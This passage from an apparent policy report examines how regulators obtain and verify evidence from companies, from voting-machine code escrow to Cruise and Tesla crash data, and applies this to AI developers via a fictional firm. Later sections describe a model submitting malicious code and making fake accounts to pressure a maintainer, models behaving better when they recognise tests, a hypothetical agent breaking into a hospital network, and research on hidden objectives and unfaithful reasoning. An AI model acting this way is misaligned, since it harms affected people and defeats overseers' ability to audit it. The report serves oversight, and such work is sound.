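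On 26 March, California Secretary of State Bowen asked ES&S for a working InkaVote system, which Los Angeles used, and its source code within 30 days, according to her office's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*. She repeated the demand in May and twice in June. ES&S finished delivering everything on 26 June, too late for the university's reviewers. Bowen withdrew approval on 3 August because ES&S had prevented a review, so she did not have to prove that the machine was faulty.

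According to Government Technology, a withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away, and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. If ES&S had delayed her decision by another three days, Los Angeles could have used the machine in the primary without a review.

Bowen then hired other experts, who found a weak home-made cipher and tamper seals that came off with household chemicals. She reapproved the system on 2 January, five weeks before the primary, but only to warn voters about mistakes on their ballots, not to count official votes. Los Angeles already used it this way, so the threat had produced the code and an inspection without depriving the county of its equipment. In Florida, daily fines had still not made CMI hand over its breathalyser code after more than a year.

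### Wisconsin's dispute over access

The Wisconsin Legislature requires manufacturers to put their vote-counting code in escrow within 90 days of approval and to deposit any change within ten days. Candidates involved in a recount can have experts review the code under a confidentiality agreement. Jill Stein, the Green Party's 2016 presidential candidate, asked for access that December.

A testing laboratory retrieved the code and separated the parts that recorded and counted votes. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Jill Stein Campaign Request for Access to Software Components* describes the two sides' very different interpretations of "access". Stein's experts wanted to spend 145 person-weeks looking for security flaws and testing whether someone could exploit them. The manufacturers, ES&S and Dominion, proposed that the experts read each machine's audit logs and watch it count 100 test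 ballots, without seeing any source code.

In March 2018, the commission gave 12 people three weeks to read the code, analyse it with software and mark test ballots. It refused to let them test security because it thought the law covered only whether the machines had counted accurately. Stein's campaign had argued that nobody can judge accuracy without knowing whether an intruder could change the count. The commission answered that a hypothetical flaw doesn't show what happened in the election, and a recount, more than half of it by hand, had found no sign of tampering.

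ES&S and Dominion then sued to stop the experts from publishing any conclusions. Judge Stephen Ehlke answered that an opinion "is not by itself proprietary information", according to the Associated Press' *Review of Wisconsin voting machines could be made public*. ES&S appealed and lost in the Wisconsin Court of Appeals in April 2020 (*Dominion Voting Sys., Inc. v. Wis. Elections Comm'n*). The state's supreme court didn't take the case, so Stein's victory stood. But Schwab's *Stein Recount Scores Legal Wins*, published in a Green Party newspaper, reports that the manufacturers' litigation had already kept her experts from examining the code before that year's presidential election.

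ES&S and Dominion were able to cause a delay of nearly four years without hiding or destroying anything, because the statute had left open what reviewers could do with the code and what they could say afterwards. A law on AI escrow could include the confidentiality agreement, so nobody has to negotiate one during a crisis. It could also let reviewers start work while a court decides what they may publish.

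### The threat to delist Chinese companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities blocked it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly by citing state secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022). Fines did not solve the problem. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid $500,000 for withholding audit papers from American regulators, but the PCAOB still couldn't inspect them fully.

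In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would bar a company from American exchanges if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) couldn't inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. More than 200 China-based companies were at risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022). China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November, the National Law Review reported. In December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time.

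In its *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB credited the law with giving it leverage. The agency had an interest in praising a law that strengthened it, but it did gain access within two years of the law's passage, which supports its claim. The inspections were also useful, as the first reports, in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits examined.

The threat also recurs, because the PCAOB reassesses its access every year, as CCH explains. Congress shortened the deadline to two years in December 2022. If China stopped cooperating, it would put its companies at risk again, whereas a fixed fine gives a company no further reason to comply once it has paid. But exclusion let some companies avoid inspection by leaving. Five state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced their departure from the New York Stock Exchange two weeks before the agreement.

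### Brazil's ban on X

Brazil shut X out of the country in 2024 to make it block accounts, rather than to obtain information. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered X to block users he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X called the orders censorship, refused, and closed its Brazilian office in August. When it failed to name a legal representative in the country, Moraes had internet providers block the site from 30 August.

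Within about three weeks X began to comply. It named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, after 39 days. X complied much faster than it has since the EU fined it in December 2025, but Moraes had also put pressure on X by taking money from its Brazilian accounts and those of Starlink, the satellite internet company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk.

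The ban cut off more than 20 million users, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. Moraes also threatened people who got around it with fines of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. An AI developer might resist for longer than X did, because it can't take back a secret once someone has seen it, while X could block the accounts in minutes and restore them if it later won.

### When is a threat of exclusion credible?

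A company will take the threat of a ban seriously if losing the market would hurt it more than disclosure and it believes the authority would follow through. North Carolina could offer Diebold sales in only one state, while American exchanges offered Chinese companies capital that was hard to replace. A ban is easier for an authority to impose when the people affected have substitutes. Brazilians could move to Bluesky or Threads, and American investors could buy many of the Chinese companies' shares in Hong Kong.

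Italy has already tried excluding AI developers from its market. In March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the same authority that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data too. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone could still run the model without the company.

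A government that depends on a model can less credibly threaten to ban it. Suppose a country's tax office uses an agent made by Larkfield, the fictional developer, to check returns. If the office has dismissed the staff who used to check them, switching off the agent would leave returns unchecked, and Larkfield would know it. The problem is worse if the model helps defend government networks, because a ban could expose them to attack. The European Commission can order a recall under the AI Act, but it would face similar pressure not to if hospitals and companies across the EU relied on the model.

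Governments can prepare for this before they threaten anyone. North Carolina's law treats hand-counted paper ballots as a certified voting system, so officials always have a legal alternative to machines. A tax office could keep a contract with a second developer, use its model for a tenth of the returns, and retain enough staff for urgent cases. These precautions cost money every year, but they also protect the office if Larkfield goes bankrupt or its model breaks down.

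A partial exclusion is also easier to carry out than a complete ban. California restricted how counties could use the flawed machines but kept most of them in service. A government could stop Larkfield from winning new contracts, or keep the old version of its agent and refuse upgrades, until the company hands over its test results. Larkfield would lose sales, but the people who depend on the product would not be harmed immediately. Refusing upgrades would work poorly if the old version were the dangerous one.

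### Depositing a frontier model

Frontier models change much more often than voting machines. If Larkfield deposited a new two-terabyte version every week, the deposits would total 104 terabytes after a year. Storing them would then cost roughly $2,000 a month at a monthly rate of $20 per terabyte, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Running one version continuously on 25 chips, at $3 an hour each, would cost about $12,600 a week.

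Getting the deposited model to behave like the product would be harder. Larkfield would also have to deposit the software that runs the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters and the tools its AI agent uses. The escrow agent would need engineers who could put these together, and a model designed for Larkfield's own chips might not run elsewhere without extra work. The escrow agent should test the model when it arrives, while Larkfield's engineers still remember how they built it.

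A second copy also gives thieves another target. Larkfield could encrypt the deposit and split the key between the escrow agent, a regulator and a court, so that any two of them would be needed to open it. This protects the weights only until someone opens the deposit to run the model. Larkfield could instead keep a sealed copy in its own data centre, on storage that nobody can erase for a fixed period. That would avoid creating a new target and stop Larkfield from quietly deleting the model, but the regulator would again need Larkfield's cooperation to use it.

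North Carolina and Wisconsin tie the deposit to a sale or an approval, so their approach would not cover a model that Larkfield only uses internally. A rule tied to release would have missed the unreleased model in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. Legislators could instead require the deposit when training ends or when employees first use the model. If Larkfield refused, they could only block sales of its other products. Larkfield could call that disproportionate, but the threat would be easier to defend if the same safety team and procedures were behind those products.

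Lighter deposits avoid much of the cost and risk.

| Deposit | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and everything needed to run them | Testing the model without the developer's help | A second copy that someone could steal |
| Cryptographic fingerprint of the weights | Checking later whether a model is the original | Can't restore a deleted model |
| Safety test records | Finding out what the developer knew, and when | Covers only the tests it deposits |
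| Fingerprints of logs | Detecting later changes and deletions | Doesn't preserve the logs themselves |

A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, whatever the size of the model. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second could calculate one for Larkfield's model in just over half an hour. If a hospital sued a year later, an expert could recalculate the fingerprint and check that Larkfield had handed over the right version. The fingerprint should also cover the model's instructions and filters, because Larkfield can change how its agent behaves without touching the weights.

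Larkfield could deposit its test records in escrow within days of each test, before anyone knows which results will matter. It then couldn't rewrite an alarming report after an accident. Developers might reasonably object that their staff would run fewer tests, or write less frankly, if every result could become evidence against them. A law could reduce this risk by keeping the records sealed unless a serious incident occurs or a judge finds good reason to open them. It could also require certain tests, so that a developer can't avoid bad results by skipping the tests that might reveal them.

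Depositing logs in full would put users' privacy at risk. Larkfield could instead keep the logs itself and send the escrow agent a fingerprint of each of the day's conversations. If it later handed over only 900,000 of a day's million conversations, the fingerprints would show that 100,000 were missing. They wouldn't show whether users had asked Larkfield to delete them, so Larkfield would also have to record the reason for each deletion. The newspapers suing OpenAI could have used such fingerprints to check which conversations the company had deleted, but not to recover them.

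Fingerprints and test records are easy enough to produce that regulators could require them for every frontier model, including unreleased ones. A full sealed copy makes more sense for a model involved in a serious incident, since investigators may need to run that exact version and the developer has the most reason to retire it.

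## How can a regulator tell that what it received is complete, genuine and useful?

A regulator can rarely tell from the material alone, and usually needs a source that the company doesn't control. Crash data that Tesla said it didn't have was still on a computer from the wrecked car, and Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light after researchers measured its cars on the road. AI developers are harder to check this way because their unpublished models and most of those models' logs exist only on servers the developers own or rent.

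### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video that day, but left the dragging out of the written report it filed the same day and out of another on 11 October.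 According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

An employee also called the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxis, and said only that the car had stopped immediately and had contacted Cruise's remote staff. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

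Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise later agreed to pay the utilities commission the maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its agreement with them within three years. The three payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more, since it could no longer run driverless cars in its home state.

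NHTSA had the full video from the first day, but Cruise's description didn't match it. An AI developer could similarly report that its agent "stopped after an error" and attach a million lines of logs showing that it started again. A regulator can guard against this by building its own timeline from the raw logs before it reads the company's. It can also have the company recheck its older reports. Cruise rechecked its own and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

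### What Tesla could not find

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo in Key Largo, Florida. The car had saved data from its cameras and sensors in a file called a snapshot. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers using two identification numbers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. It found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one.

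In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data within minutes in a copy of one computer's contents. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because starting it could have destroyed the evidence.

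The plaintiffs wanted Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial. She found that Tesla had been negligent but not that it had deliberately hidden or tried to destroy the data, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs (*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). But according to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said the snapshot helped its case because it showed that the driver had time to react.

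In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when business groups filed a brief supporting the company, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

If Bloom was right, Tesla's employees sincerely believed something false about their own servers, so swearing an oath wouldn't have helped. A description of the search might have helped, because an expert who saw which two indexes Tesla had checked could have suggested looking for the confirmation message its servers had sent to the car.

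A very large delivery of documents isn't proof of compliance either. In a separate fatal crash case, a Florida state judge ordered Tesla to produce records in September and November 2023. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of testing records in July 2025, four days before a hearing on sanctions, and the judge found that it had wilfully or deliberately disregarded his orders. The format made the documents "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", according to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025).

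### Looking for what is missing

American law already requires companies that answer a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents to provide a sworn certificate. The certificate is more useful if it lists the systems that employees searched, the search terms, the dates covered and any known gaps, because the regulator can then see what was not searched.

A duty to preserve evidence should also cover people outside the company, as the Highway Patrol's role in the Tesla case suggests. If an agent made by Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital should copy its network records before anyone repairs the system.

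Interviews can reveal records that nobody knew to request. The publishers suing OpenAI say they learned about some of its search tools only when an employee testified a second time. A regulator could interview several engineers separately, have each list where Larkfield stores test results, and compare the lists.

Employees can also come forward on their own. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. EU law has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation since 2 August 2026, but it may do little to protect an engineer employed in San Francisco. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Engineers on other teams don't get this protection, although California's general whistleblower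 law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

A regulator can compare Larkfield's account with its bills from a cloud company. Suppose Larkfield discloses 40 safety tests, each of which used 64 chips for ten hours. That comes to 25,600 chip-hours, but the cloud company billed the testing team for 60,000. Failed runs and idle machines might explain the difference, or Larkfield might have left out some tests. The bills wouldn't reveal the test results, but they would give the regulator grounds to ask what the other 34,400 chip-hours were used for. A developer with its own data centres would have no such bills, but its internal scheduling records could serve the same purpose.

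A regulator can use customers' records to estimate roughly how much is missing. Suppose customers independently know of 50 incidents involving Larkfield's agent, and Larkfield's list of 400 incidents includes 40 of those. If the customers' incidents are typical, the list covers about 80% of the total, so there were roughly 500 incidents and Larkfield left out 100. Both numbers are probably higher in reality, because Larkfield is most likely to have recorded the incidents that customers notice.

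### Is it the same model that customers use?

In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two diesel Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens had software that reduced emissions when it recognised a laboratory test. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

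An AI developer can cheat more easily if it knows which account belongs to the evaluator. It could send that account's questions to a more cautious model, or add hidden instructions telling the model to be careful. Using ordinary customer accounts makes this harder. So does switching off logging that would track the evaluator's access, which the European Commission can require a developer to do when the Commission is the one evaluating.

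Most research on detecting a swapped model concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models and can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits resellers that claim to offer official models. Asking a model for its name doesn't work well, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues also trained software to distinguish a model's writing from that of a compressed version. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of a large model's answers failed when only a fifth of them came from a substitute model.

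*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method, which requires a copy of the model the provider claims to use. The method uses the copy to calculate how surprising each word of an answer is, compared with what the copy would probably have written. Honest providers choose different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. Too many suggest that another model wrote part of the batch.

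The table shows how often the method caught a provider that claimed to offer the model Qwen3.8-27B but replaced 10% of its answers. In these tests, the auditor asked for answers of ordinary length.

| Model that wrote the replaced answers | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same developer | 99% | 100% |
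| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in access fees. The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. But the last row is worrying for a regulator, because a developer that wanted to pass a safety test would probably substitute a close relative of its product rather than a rival's model. The method may be better at catching hidden instructions. One service openly added its own instructions, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones.

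One audit alarm isn't enough to accuse a developer of fraud. If a regulator ran three independent audits, each with a 69% chance of catching a cheat and a 6.9% chance of a false alarm, at least one would catch a cheat 97% of the time, but at least one would also flag an honest developer 19% of the time. Requiring two alarms out of three would reduce the chance of falsely accusing an honest developer to 1.4% and still catch a cheat 77% of the time. Real audits wouldn't be fully independent, since an unusual but legitimate setting could cause a false alarm in all three.

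These statistics assume that the provider doesn't notice the audit. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method designed to withstand this. But when Mei and colleagues adapted it to allow for honest differences in settings, it never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and recommended secure hardware.

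A regulator also has no copy of a frontier developer's secret model to compare with. It could help if Larkfield deposited a fingerprint of the weights for each version it releases. The regulator would collect a few hundred answers through ordinary accounts, and Larkfield would load the matching weights into a secure enclave, where remote attestation could confirm the fingerprint. The enclave would then score the answers in the way Mei and colleagues describe, so the regulator would get the comparison without holding the weights. This comparison might still miss a very similar model. Larkfield would also need to deposit a new fingerprint whenever it compressed the model to save money.

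### When the model recognises the test

A developer can provide the right model and the regulator can still get a misleading test result, because the model may detect the test and behave differently. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested.

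Anthropic may have made the newer models safer, or the models may behave better when a situation looks like a test. A regulator can't tell which is true from a count of attacks. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, a developer may not have intended any deception, since a model can learn from its training what tests look like.

Evaluators can use more realistic tests and compare the results with logs of how customers use the model. Access to the model's internal computations allows a more direct check of whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. An outside evaluator who can only send the model questions can't run this experiment.

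### What Minnesota learned from the breathalyser code

Minnesota drivers got to examine the code of CMI's Intoxilyzer after the state sued the company. A driver first asked for the code in 2006, and courts later granted similar requests in more than 4,200 cases, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court. One judge, Jerome Abrams, heard the evidence for cases across the state in December 2010.

The code filled more than 1,100 printed pages. The main firm the drivers hired to study it concluded that the machine measured breath alcohol correctly. Another of the drivers' experts spent six and a half hours with the code in Kentucky and then ran his own experiments, which he said exposed several weaknesses. Abrams gave the experiments little weight because the expert hadn't documented them properly.

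The experts did confirm one fault. The machine needed at least 1.1 litres of breath, but in one version of the software, blowing very hard raised the minimum to about 1.8 litres. The machine could then report a "deficient sample" from a driver who had blown enough, and police could charge that driver with refusing the test.

In June 2012 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the machine's numerical results, with three justices dissenting. It also agreed with Abrams that "deficient sample" reports from that version were unreliable without other evidence, such as an officer's observations.

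An early demand for the state forensic laboratory's emails to CMI might have revealed the fault years sooner, without anyone having to read the code. Laboratory staff had been emailing CMI about rejected samples since 2006 and had tested the machines themselves. The code was still useful for establishing that the fault didn't affect the alcohol readings.

### Which material answers which question?

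In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a system to account. Even experts can't always tell from reading a program what it will do, and its behaviour also depends on the data it receives. An outsider may not be able to tell whether the published code is the code the company ran. They recommend that companies commit to a decision rule in advance and later prove that they followed it, which is the idea behind depositing fingerprints.

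Their argument is even stronger for a language model, because a safe model and a dangerous one may run on identical code and differ only in their weights. The source code still matters for safety controls outside the model, such as a filter meant to stop an agent from entering other companies' networks.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes a related case against relying on questions alone. Auditors can ask only a tiny share of the questions people might put to a model. With access to its weights, they can search for failures more efficiently or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents, training data and internal test results, which would show them where to look.

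Later experiments partly support them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams look for it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only ask questions didn't. Four teams and one specially built model are limited evidence. Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits also showed that not every question needs such deep access, so the material a regulator needs depends on what it wants to know.

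| Safety question | Most useful material | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | A version without safety filters, and permission to train it further | Whether the filters would stop a real customer |
| Do the safeguards work in practice? | Ordinary accounts and logs of real use | Rare failures that nobody has triggered |
| Does the model behave better during tests? | Its internal computations and logs of real use | Whether researchers have interpreted the computations correctly |
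| What did an agent do during an incident? | Raw logs and the victim's own records | Why the agent did it |
| What did the company know beforehand? | Internal test results, messages and interviews | Whether the company's tests were any good |

Finding out why an agent did something is especially difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning can omit what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models hints that changed their answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Larkfield's logs might therefore contain a plausible but incomplete explanation for the break-in. To test it, the hospital's expert would have to rerun the same version of the agent, changing one condition at a time, which is possible only if Larkfield has kept that version.
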